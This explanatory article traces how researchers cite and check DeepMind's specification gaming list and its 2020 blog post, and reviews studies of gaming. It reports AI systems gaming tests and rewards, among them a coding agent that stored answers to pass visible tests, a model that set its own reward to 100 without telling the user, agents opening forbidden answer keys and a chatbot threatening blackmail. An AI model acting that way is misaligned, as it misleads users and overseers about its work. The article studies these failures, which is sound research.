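# How researchers have cited, reused and checked DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples

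## The list, the 2020 blog post and the terms they use

In artificial intelligence, specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what was intended. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, has kept a public list of examples in a spreadsheet since April 2018, and anyone may propose an addition. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explained the subject at greater length in *Specification gaming*, published on DeepMind's blog on 21 April 2020. Machine-learning papers now routinely cite the list, the blog post or both.

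One well-known entry in the list, "Boat race", concerns CoastRunners, a computer game in which the player steers a boat round a course. According to OpenAI, which ran the experiment, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with racing well, so they trained a program on the score. The boat went in circles, hitting the same targets again and again, and never finished the race.

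### Reward, and what can go wrong with it

The boat's program learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent (the program that acts) takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes that Krakovna co-wrote, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training gradually produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over the long run.

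The designer's intent enters that procedure only through the numbers. If the robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, it can do well by hiding things under the table. A measurable reward that stands in for what the designer really wants is called a proxy reward, and the score in CoastRunners is one. Proxies often work fine, but they fail when an agent finds a way to raise the proxy that does nothing for the real aim.

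Many entries in the list don't involve reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm generates a population of candidate designs, scores each with a "fitness function", and keeps and varies the best. One such algorithm, GenProg, repairs faulty software. Its developers gave it a broken sorting program and checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

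Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", which is broad enough to cover both cases. They also use "specification" broadly, to include the reward, the training environment and any auxiliary rewards the designer adds to help learning.

Those auxiliary rewards account for several entries on the list. An agent can take a very long time to stumble on the finished task, so designers often reward it for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. In one entry from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for moving towards a goal point and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around the goal, because it earned the bonus during part of every lap.

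A known way to avoid this is to assign every situation s a number Φ(s), called a potential, and make the bonus for moving from s to s′ equal to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. When γ is 1, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so riding in circles earns no net bonus. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form don't change the best policy. Bonuses of other forms may change it, and the blog post attributes the boat's circling to this kind of faulty shaping.

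In a comment on Krakovna's original announcement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, a reader objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows the user's intent and chooses to violate it. The definition only compares an outcome with what the designer intended, so GenProg's empty list qualifies even though GenProg surely had no representation of anyone's intentions.

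The related term "reward hacking" means getting high reward in an unintended way, but it is used loosely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments that Krakovna co-designed, called the problem "reward gaming". A machine-learning lecture at the University of Illinois lists "specification gaming" and "clever Hans" as other names for reward hacking, the second after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. Some authors use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training. Krakovna's announcement of the list used "specification gaming" as the wider term, which included agents hacking a reward function and evolutionary algorithms gaming a fitness function.

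Reward tampering means interfering with the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward. The AI company Anthropic contrasts it with specification gaming using two examples of language models. In the specification gaming example, a model rates a user's poem highly even though its internal monologue shows that it thought the poem was bad. In the tampering example, a model changes its own training reward to always be a perfect 100 and doesn't tell the user.

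Even in Krakovna's own writing, the line between gaming and tampering has shifted. When the discussion forum LessWrong held a retrospective on its 2018 posts, she reviewed her announcement and sorted cases by where the mistake lay. She called a case reward gaming if people had designed the reward function wrongly, as with the boat, and tampering if they had implemented it wrongly or left it embedded in the agent's environment. In one case, an agent playing the arcade game Q*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and brought in close to a million points, and she therefore classed it as tampering. She added that nobody yet had a real example of an agent gaining control of the reward channel itself, which seemed to her qualitatively different from exploiting a bug.

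The blog post made simulator bugs a separate class of specification gaming, which it attributed to the designer's false assumptions. It reserved "tampering" for cases where an agent manipulates the stored objective, whether that is a reward function on a computer or the preferences in a person's head. Anthropic's example fits this narrower sense. Counts of "tampering" from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the word in the same sense.

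*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as desired. People confuse this with the terms above, but it can happen even when the reward is correct, whereas specification gaming starts from a faulty specification.

### How the list came about

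By early 2018 several people had collected stories of this sort. The independent writer Gwern Branwen kept some on a web page about the old tale of a neural network trained to spot tanks. Joel Lehman and colleagues had gathered anecdotes from researchers in evolutionary computation, and Catherine Olsson also had a list. Irpan (2018) described several cases in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long critique of the field. He warned that his selection leaned towards work from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, which was most visible to him. In June 2018 he added a note asking anyone citing an example to cite the paper it came from.

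Krakovna merged these collections. In April 2018 she announced the result in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, where she called it a master list, meant to be comprehensive and up to date, and linked to a form for submitting more examples. She put the examples into a common format and shortened or clarified some of the summaries. She later wrote that the earlier collectors and the people who used the form had done most of the finding and summarising.

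A copy of the list stored in a public git repository in April 2024, under the title *Specification Gaming Examples*, preserves its format. Each row has a title, a one- or two-sentence description, a video or image where one exists, the authors and original source with a link, and a credit for whoever brought the example to the list. Of the 62 entries, 12 credit Lehman and colleagues and 10 credit Branwen, in some cases jointly with others. Four came from anonymous submissions. The sources include conference papers, a tweet, a Hacker News comment, a GitHub issue and several videos. Readers can use the links to check how well the descriptions match the sources.

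Krakovna also curates the list. In the announcement she called specification gaming "a somewhat vague category" and limited the list to behaviours that are clearly hacks, as opposed to merely suboptimal solutions. Her later review also excludes behaviour that is simply surprising. In the blog post, she and her co-authors placed unexpected solutions on a spectrum. At the good end they put Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and was pivotal in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Near the other end is a robot arm that flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it. They wrote that they had no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, so deciding what belongs on the list takes judgement. Some entries are borderline. The description of an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge includes a caution that this may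 be an intentional feature of the game.

The list grew fast at first and then slowly. It launched with 30 entries. The form had brought in another 20 by the time Krakovna wrote a review for LessWrong, which announced the results of its vote on the 2018 posts in January 2020. The April 2020 blog post gives the total as "around 60". The copy with 62 entries was added to its repository four years later, but its most recent source dates from 2021, so it is probably an older version of the spreadsheet.

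A fuller copy on GitHub, with sources up to 2023, has 69 examples. It is wrongly headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*. Each description separates the intended goal, the actual behaviour and the misspecified goal. This change may be partly due to Peter Vamplew, a reinforcement-learning researcher whom Krakovna thanks for help with more structured descriptions. Longterm Wiki describes the list as having "hundreds of examples". Both copies have far fewer, though the spreadsheet may have grown since 2023.

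A few of the list's entries involve language models. The 62-entry copy contains one, a text generator that optimised for negative sentiment in fluent English because a programming error flipped the sign of its reward. The 69-entry copy labels seven entries "Language model". Besides the text generator, they include Meta's Galactica inventing scientific papers, a summariser that produced gibberish because its only reward was a standard word-overlap score, and models that agreed more with views the user had expressed.

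Two more examples concern Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insisted to one user that a date in December 2022 was still in the future and threatened to blackmail another. Both fit the definition poorly. The copy gives their misspecified goal as predicting the most likely next word, but outsiders do not know in detail how Microsoft trained the system, so it is hard to say what specification it gamed. The summariser fits much better because the score and the failure are both on record.

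### Why it spread

Krakovna was surprised by how widely people used the list. In her review, she attributed its success to it being fun, standardised, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. She estimated that she had spent about 10 hours making and maintaining it so far, and wondered whether other safety resources might take as little time to produce.

Readers have found the list fun. In November 2018 Jason Kottke's blog ran a selection from the spreadsheet as *How AI Agents Cheat*, and Boing Boing called the list "incredibly fun-to-read". This kind of attention brought in new submissions. The Illinois lecture also directs students to "an entertaining list".

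She also argued that the list's size matters. People shown one example tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole, but people shown 50 find it harder to believe that closing loopholes one at a time will be enough. This appeal to intuition seems fair, but limited. Fifty cases gathered over decades of research show that loopholes come in many forms. Because the list collects only failures, though, it can't be used to estimate how often a typical project runs into one.

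A LessWrong reader described a different benefit. Before the list existed, the reader would make up an example in conversation, confident that it was representative but unable to say that it had ever happened. The list supplied cases that the reader "knew had actually happened", each with a source to follow up, though that confidence is justified only if the entries are accurate.

### The blog post of April 2020

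The post had nine authors and was written for machine-learning researchers, especially those in reinforcement learning. Many of them had reason to dismiss specification gaming. If an Atari game is used as a benchmark for a learning algorithm, an agent that finds a loophole has shown that the algorithm is good at maximising the objective it was given. Krakovna and colleagues agree, and write that specification gaming is a good sign within algorithm design. It becomes a problem when someone wants the agent to do the intended task, such as stacking blocks, and the fault then lies in the specification rather than the algorithm.

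The 2020 blog post then argues that better algorithms make the problem worse. A strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that exploits a small error in the reward, while a weak one may never find it and so may end up closer to what the designer intended. Researchers therefore have to get better at specifying tasks as algorithms get better at solving them. The post gives reasoning for this claim but no measurements.

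Four illustrated examples carry the discussion: the flipped Lego block, the circling boat, a simulated hand that hovered between camera and object, and a simulated walker that slid along the ground. The authors tie each to a source of error, which can be the description of the final outcome, the shaping reward, the human feedback or the physics simulator. They close with three open challenges:

- capturing the human concept of a task faithfully in a reward function;
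- avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, or designing agents that correct such assumptions and do not exploit them;
- avoiding reward tampering.

*Specification gaming* (2020) was posted under the same title on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, on 6 May 2020. One reader asked why the problem should be divided this way, and what would be left to solve if a reward function really captured the human concept. The authors replied that even a perfect concept has to be implemented, and that the implementation can rest on false assumptions about the environment or be open to tampering by the agent. They added that the post was meant as an accessible introduction connecting the views of machine-learning researchers and people working on safety, not as a principled breakdown or a source of new concepts. Another reader thought the post could leave designers of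 learning algorithms believing there was nothing for them to do.

The list is a changing collection of dozens of cases, kept by one curator and with hardly any argument, while the post is a fixed text by nine people that makes an argument using a handful of cases. Citations often confuse the two, for instance by giving the spreadsheet's address with the reference "Krakovna et al. (2020)", which belongs to the post. Both describe behaviour that was first reported elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, handles this correctly in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), which cites the post for the boat, the hand and the walker and describes them as examples that researchers at DeepMind "chronicled".

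## How reinforcement-learning papers cite the list and the blog post

A paper might cite the list or the blog post to define specification gaming, to show that it is common, to borrow a stock example such as the boat race, or to send readers to the list. Four reinforcement-learning works from 2022 to 2026 mostly cite them to show that specification gaming is common. These works come from keyword searches and a reading by hand, not a census, so they illustrate how people in the field use the citation but can't show how often they use it in each way.

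*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes what it describes as the first formal definition of reward hacking. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies what goes wrong when a system learns its reward from preferences between pairs of behaviours. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) is a textbook that covers the whole subject for graduate students and engineers. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) builds a toy cleaning task with a loophole.

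| Work | Words in the citing sentence | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | examples "abound"; "an extensive list" | Gaming is widespread; the list is a resource |
| Tien and colleagues | "known to commonly occur"; "only mentioned anecdotally" | Gaming is common; the evidence is informal |
| Bista | "widely used catalog"; "dozens of real cases" | The list is a resource; the cases are real |
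| Osei | "documented extensively" | Gaming is widespread, including in deployed systems |

None of the four papers clearly uses the citation for a definition or a stock example. Skalse and colleagues open with the boat race but credit it to its original source, as Irpan had asked authors to do. Papers on language models sometimes cite the post for its definition, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) does.

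Researchers may have cited a blog post partly because they had few alternatives. Skalse and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, a 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues was the first peer-reviewed work specifically on reward hacking. Before then, anyone who wanted a general reference had to cite an informal source or a paper on a related topic.

### Whether examples abound

The claim that there are many examples, both in reinforcement learning and elsewhere in AI, is the easiest to defend. The list has dozens of cases, from games and robotics to evolutionary search and program repair. Even if half of them turned out to be wrong, many would remain, in settings that have little in common.

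Skalse and colleagues credit the "extensive list" to Krakovna et al. (2020), but their bibliography entry is for the blog post and gives no web address. The post works through only four cases itself and links to the list, so a reader who looks up the reference has to follow that link to reach the list. Bista cites the "catalog" with the same names and year, although the list began two years earlier.

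Before the blog post appeared in April 2020, researchers could cite only the list. A 2018 paper on failures that arise among several AI systems refers readers to Krakovna's "extensive list of concrete examples" for cases involving only one system. The list suits this citation, which points to examples and makes no claim about how frequent they are.

Tien and colleagues go further, citing the post alongside Ng and colleagues' 1999 paper on reward shaping for the claim that hacking and gaming "commonly occur" in reinforcement learning. Krakovna and colleagues do write that "these behaviours are common", but the rest of their sentence gives a count of around 60 examples, and Ng and colleagues' main result is a proof about which shaping rewards are safe to add. Neither group measured how often gaming happens. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) again cites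 the post for the claim that hacking is "common for RL agents".

The next sentence in Tien and colleagues cites the post again, this time to illustrate that people often mention these behaviours "only anecdotally", without studying them. This is a better use of the post. It's odd to cite one source for both claims in consecutive sentences, but the claims don't contradict each other if "commonly" just means that many researchers have run into the problem.

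### Real cases and deployed systems

By "real cases", Bista may mean cases that happened, as opposed to thought experiments. The list is then the right source to cite, provided its entries are accurate. If Bista means cases outside a simulator or laboratory, the support is much weaker, because none of the post's four worked cases is a system that anyone had put into service.

Krakovna and colleagues anticipated this objection. They grant that simulator bugs can seem irrelevant to the real world, where there is no simulator, but reply that the underlying problem is that the designer assumed something false about the environment, which can happen anywhere. They give the example of a traffic management system whose designers forget that the routing infrastructure may have software bugs or security holes that the system could exploit. The argument seems reasonable, but the traffic system is hypothetical,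 as they make clear.

So the post supports only the part about simulated systems in Osei's claim that researchers have documented specification gaming extensively "across both simulated and real-deployed systems". The list would give a little support for the part about deployed systems, since its fuller copy includes Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the public used. But the Bing entries fit the definition poorly, and a handful of entries isn't extensive documentation.

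The claim may still be true. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a well-documented form of gaming during deployment, and cites several other works for this. A reader who wants evidence about deployed systems can look to sources like those.

Osei also describes the cleaning task as "in the spirit of" the blog post and of Skalse and colleagues' paper. The blog post didn't introduce an environment of its own. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Krakovna co-designed, is a closer precedent, but it isn't in Osei's bibliography.

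Bista's textbook draws little on the list for its own examples. It gives five without sources, including a drone that earns a reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. The example suits the book, which uses drones and communication networks throughout. But it reads like a plausible scenario rather than a documented case, and because it comes just after the sentence about "dozens of real cases", a student could easily mistake it for one of them.

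### Why the list can't give a rate

Bista calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue" in deep reinforcement learning. Even a long list of failures can't establish how often reward hacking happens, because it leaves out the cases where gaming could have happened and didn't.

Suppose researchers have carried out N projects in which an agent could have gamed its objective. Gaming occurred in a fraction p of them, and a fraction r of those cases reached the list. The number of entries, n, is then

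n = N × p × r.

Of the figures needed to estimate how often specification gaming occurs, only the number of listed cases is known. Suppose it is 60. If there were 1,000 projects and every case reached the list, the rate would be 6%. If only one case in ten reached the list, the rate would be 60%. With 100,000 projects and one case in ten reported, it would be 0.6%. These project counts and reporting rates are invented, but nothing in the list rules any of them out.

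The fraction r surely depends on the kind of case. A video of a robot doing something absurd makes a good submission, but a researcher who quickly fixes a dull loophole in a reward function and publishes only the version that worked has little reason to report it. Striking examples make gaming look more prominent than it is, while unreported fixes hide it, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

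The spreadsheet also has no column for the number of runs, so an entry may describe a single unusual run or something that happened every time. Training depends on chance, and researchers fix the random elements of a run with a number called a seed. In the chapter on evaluation, Bista writes, "Reporting one seed is not evaluation. It is an anecdote."

In the textbook, Bista recommends detecting reward hacking by logging the real task metrics separately from the reward and inspecting the highest-scoring episodes. A team that did this for every run could also help fill in the missing figures by reporting how often the reward rose while the real metric got worse.

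A rate also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer completely. Skalse and colleagues count pairs of reward functions. They call a pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect under each function. One of the functions can be the proxy and the other the true objective. Hackability means that some change of policy would improve the proxy score and make the true result worse.

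Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Although this proxy leaves out the kitchen, switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

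This reassuring result depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean only the attic, with probability one in ten, which has an expected value of 0.1 both on the proxy and to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 on the proxy and 1 to the owner. The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy, so the pair is hackable.

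Skalse and colleagues prove that this is generally the case. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. If two reward functions assign different relative rewards to the actions, and the policy can change by arbitrarily small amounts, some change will raise one sum and lower the other. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank every policy identically or include a constant function. With a finite set of policies, there are always some less trivial unhackable pairs.

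Nearly every pair of reward functions is therefore hackable. Yet the paper also says that in systems that learn their reward functions, reward hacking "has usually been avoidable in practice", given some care. It calls its definition "arguably too strict", because the definition also counts policies that training would be very unlikely to find, and it describes hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". Examples can still abound, because a problem that is possible almost everywhere but rare in any given project can produce a long list over a few decades.

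A run in which nothing went wrong can still be hard to classify. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A team that stopped training before the collapse would record a success. The rate of gaming therefore depends on both how long people train their agents and how they write their rewards.

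Near the end of the post, Krakovna and colleagues write that the list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem and the sheer number of ways" an agent can game a specification. This is slightly imprecise, because the list is good evidence for the number of ways but provides little evidence of magnitude, if that means how often gaming happens or how much harm it does.

### What the citing papers measured

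Two of the papers also collected their own figures. Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. For each task they generated about 52,000 comparisons between pairs of behaviours, using a known true reward to decide which was better. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained a policy to maximise the learned reward.

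The learned rewards looked excellent on paper. On comparisons that they hadn't seen in training, they picked the better behaviour between 92.8% and 97.6% of the time, depending on the task. But the policies did badly, as these success rates show:

| Task | Policy trained on the learned reward | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 60% | 99% |
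| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In almost all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth when it should have used the distance between them, so it favoured moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Tien and colleagues also ruled out policy training as the cause, because the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one in all three tasks.

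These are true rates, since both failures and successes were recorded, and they are averaged over three seeds. But they measure how policies performed within three tasks that the authors present as benchmarks exhibiting the problem, so we can't infer from them what share of all tasks would exhibit it. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues found hacking in 5 of 9 settings. That figure has a similar limitation, because Pan and colleagues constructed the proxy rewards by hand to see whether they would lead to hacking.

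Osei calls the existing evidence "largely observational" and responds by designing a cleaning task with a deliberate loophole. The task uses a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four of them and a disposal bin in another. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover the dirt with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt earns the same reward as removing it. After 500 episodes of training, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

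A second robot received a penalty whenever it covered dirt, and another if it was still holding dirt when time ran out. It used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. The penalty may not be the only cause of this result, because Osei's fix also included demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch of training data.

Osei proves that, in this environment, the rise in the sensor's count equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalties. The number of penalties therefore measures the gap between proxy and true reward exactly. For the second robot, the published totals are a rise of 3, with 2 deliveries and 1 penalty. Since this robot covered nothing, the penalty must be for dirt it was still carrying at the end. This conflicts with Osei's statement that the final policy involved no abandonment.

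The experiment provides a controlled comparison, which the list can't. But it used only one layout, with a loophole that Osei added deliberately. It shows that a standard algorithm can find such a loophole without being steered towards it, but not how often this happens when designers are trying to avoid loopholes.

### Counting the citations

There seems to be no reliable count of the papers that cite the list or the post. Two web searches in October 2026 found no figure from Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, two large free citation indexes. A figure from either would need careful interpretation, because citation indexes match bibliography entries to records of works. Matching is easiest for a published paper with a stable title and a permanent identifier, but the post is a web page that has moved several times.

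Fox (2020), in *DeepMind team on specification gaming*, linked to the blog post two days after its publication, when it was in an "article" folder on DeepMind's .com site. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* gives a shorter address on the same site. By the time of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, a paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, the post had moved to the "discover" section of a new .google site. *CheatBench (September 2026)*, a test of reward gaming in AI agents, gives the current address, which drops "discover". Osei's preprint gives the older "discover" address.

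At least one former address, which combined the .google site with the old "article" folder, has stopped working. When Longterm Wiki saved the page from that address in March 2026, it got the message "Page not found". It recorded the server's response code as 200, which normally means a page has loaded properly, so software that checked only the code would have counted the link as good.

The blog post by Krakovna and colleagues also appears on other sites, so citations with different addresses can refer to the same text. The list links to a copy on Medium, and another copy is on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A commenter there had asked Krakovna to cross-post it, expecting that people would link to it much more often if it was available on those sites.

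The list goes by more than one name. One online bibliography records *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna's announcement of the list on 2 April 2018, as a separate work, with an AI-generated abstract that calls it a "paper". Searching by author and year can also turn up the wrong work, since "Krakovna et al., 2018" in Skalse and colleagues' bibliography is a paper on penalising side effects.

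An index that splits the post across several records will undercount its citations, and one that merges the post with the list will count citations of the list as citations of the post. Even without these errors, a count of citing papers would include Tien and colleagues' paper only once, although it cites the post both for the claim that gaming is common and for the claim that the evidence is anecdotal.

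## How papers on language models cite them

Researchers who study chatbots and coding agents also cite the blog post, although none of its examples involves a language model. Eight works published between 2024 and 2026 list it in their bibliographies. Like the reinforcement-learning papers, these works come from keyword searches and are only illustrations.

Five of them show the range of subjects. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, by McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), studies what OpenAI's models do when they can see their own reward and try again. *SpecBench*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), tests coding agents, which write, run and revise software with little supervision. Two papers measure how often current models exploit flaws in a variety of tasks: *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and two colleagues, and *CheatBench*,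 by Long Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, by William Parris, is a theoretical paper on how human feedback shapes chatbots.

### From a robot hand to chatbots and coding agents

One case in the post is fairly directly relevant to chatbots. Krakovna and colleagues point out that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it, so designers can have a system learn its reward from people's feedback. In their example, the simulated hand fooled the person judging whether it had grasped anything.

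Developers later used the same general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot can earn reward by agreeing. Phan and colleagues describe this behavior, called sycophancy, as an early form of the problem in language models.

The closest precedent for coding agents is GenProg's empty list, which passed an automatic check. It appears in DeepMind's list but not in the post. People who delegate software to coding agents also rely on automatic tests, because the agents produce more code than anyone can review. In Zhao and colleagues' most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a table of stored answers that passed 97% of the tests it could see and none of the hidden ones.

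The other three works do the same in their titles. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is subtitled "Revisiting AI Safety Gridworlds", after the 2017 test environments. *Building to the Test* (2026) is subtitled "Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested", which nearly restates the 2020 definition for software. Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025) offers a small environment for eliciting "specification gaming behaviors" in language models.

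### Gaming after training has ended

In the post's worked examples, training gradually turned a loophole into the agent's policy. But the developers of a deployed language model have usually stopped adjusting its parameters, and the model receives no reward when it answers a user. If it exploits a loophole, the tendency must come from its earlier training, from what it infers from the request, or from both.

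Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call this "deployment-time specification gaming". In one of their tasks, the user says that a script will check the work, but one of the task files is empty and the script accepts any answer in the right format, including an invented one. They suggest that this behaviour may often arise from reward hacking in training. But they can't say how much of it carries over from exploits that training rewarded, and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that this training produces.

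Zhao and colleagues cite DeepMind's blog post for the term "reward hacking", together with Skalse and colleagues' formal definition. In a footnote, they distinguish a narrow sense of the term, which covers only training, from a broader one that covers exploiting any evaluation, even after training. The post doesn't use the term, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two senses. This does little harm when a writer treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, but readers can't tell from the citation whether a claim is about training or about use.

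McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiments fall in between. The model attempts a task, is shown its reward, writes down how it could do better and tries again, all within one context window (the text the model can take into account at once). The process involves a reward and trial and error, as with the boat, but the model's parameters never change. They call this "in-context reinforcement learning" and describe the result as reward hacking. Whether it fits the narrow sense depends on whether this process counts as training.

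The post's definition applies to deployed models better than its examples do. The definition mentions neither reward nor training, and Krakovna and colleagues introduce it with two cases from outside computing: King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a student who copies another student's homework. The student is arguably closer to a deployed model than the boat is, because a student can take an easy route to a good mark on a single assignment, without thousands of rewarded attempts beforehand.

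Their hypothetical traffic system is more like a system that might be deployed. It could earn high reward by giving users good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. This resembles the worry that a chatbot could shape its users' preferences, but a thought experiment isn't evidence that any deployed system has done so.

### How the definition changed

Some papers reword the definition when they cite it, though Parris repeats it almost exactly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe specification gaming as taking actions that are undesired "yet score highly" on an evaluation function. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' introduction, the system earns high reward by solving the task "in an unintended (and often undesirable) way", but in their background section it earns high reward "without completing the intended task".

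Whether a behavior counts as gaming can depend on which of these versions is used. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent finds the official fix in the project's history and copies it. The bug is gone and the tests pass. If the user just wanted working software, this isn't gaming under any of the definitions. If the user expected the agent to work out the fix itself, it is gaming under the definitions in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' paper and McKee-Reid and colleagues' introduction. It is less clear whether it is gaming under the definitions in McKee-Reid and colleagues' background section and the post, because that depends on whether "the intended task" or "the intended outcome" includes doing the work independently.

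The newer wordings therefore put more weight on conduct, and *CheatBench* goes further. Phan and colleagues count looking for the existing fix as cheating because of the expectations their assignments set up, though they accept that retrieving a published solution can be fine in ordinary software work. They also count failed attempts, such as when an agent tries to open an answer key and can't. The 2020 definition wouldn't cover that case because the agent hasn't satisfied any specification, so it is sensible that they don't cite the post for their definition of cheating.

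In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues extend the idea by measuring reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rate on the tests it is given and its pass rate on hidden tests that combine the same features. Deliberate tricks were rare. Much more often, an agent had written a database whose features worked separately but failed when a query combined them, and Zhao and colleagues say that this isn't deliberate reward hacking.

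The 2020 definition covers that database, which passes the visible tests but doesn't do what the developer wanted. Krakovna, however, restricted the list to clear hacks, and a program with badly connected parts probably wouldn't qualify. The listed examples met a stricter standard than some of the cases that papers now introduce by citing them.

### Who got the specification wrong

In the post's examples, the people who wrote the objective generally decided what counted as success, so Krakovna and colleagues could attribute the problem to the specification. With a deployed model, the developer chooses the training rewards and the user writes the request. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues allow for this by counting behaviour that a model's "developers or users" did not intend.

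The split makes it harder to say whose mistake the gaming reveals. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize an article that turns out to be missing, the model invents a summary, and the user checks it only loosely. Although the check was poor, the request was clear, and most people would think the model should have reported the missing file. The fault may well lie in what the developer rewarded months earlier. The post doesn't cover this split, so citing it can't establish who should fix the problem.

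Unlike the boat's score, a prompt can also forbid an exploit in plain words. In *CheatBench*, Phan and colleagues found that reminders such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it. A model that cheats for a better score despite such a reminder breaks one part of its specification to satisfy another, so it's debatable whether it still "satisfies the literal specification."

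The older cases, such as GenProg's, are also poor evidence about what a language model represents when it games a task. In *CheatBench*, Phan and colleagues show a run in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. Parris, by contrast, deliberately avoids explaining chatbots' failures through deception or agency. Both papers can cite the post without contradiction because its definition applies whether or not a failure is explained that way.

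The post's argument about better algorithms also doesn't show that stronger language models game more. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that more capable models gamed a task more often, but Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models. The experiments measure different things, so both results may be right. A claim about capability needs support from experiments like these, and needs to specify which kind of gaming it is about.

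### Errors in the citations

Several of the citations contain mistakes, some of which are harmless.

| Work | Exact wording | What is correct | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | "Bullet (2019)" | Code Bullet is the name of a YouTube channel | Almost none |
| Zhao and colleagues | "*DeepMind Blog*, 3, 2020" | A blog post has no volume number | Almost none |
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | "DeepMind (2024)" | Nine named authors, April 2020 | Dates the definition four years late |
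| Zhao and colleagues | "catalogued gaming instances across RL and program synthesis" | Roughly true of the list, which the bibliography doesn't cite | Sends the reader to the wrong source |
| Parris | "the most comprehensive treatment" | A short introduction with a few worked cases | Makes the post seem more authoritative than it is |

"Bullet" probably comes from bibliography software that takes the last word of a name as the surname. That would also explain why McKee-Reid and colleagues cite a report on Meta's Llama 3 models as "et al., 2024" after entering its authors as "Abhimanyu Dubey et al." Their bibliography gives the channel's full name and a link to the video, so readers should find it easily.

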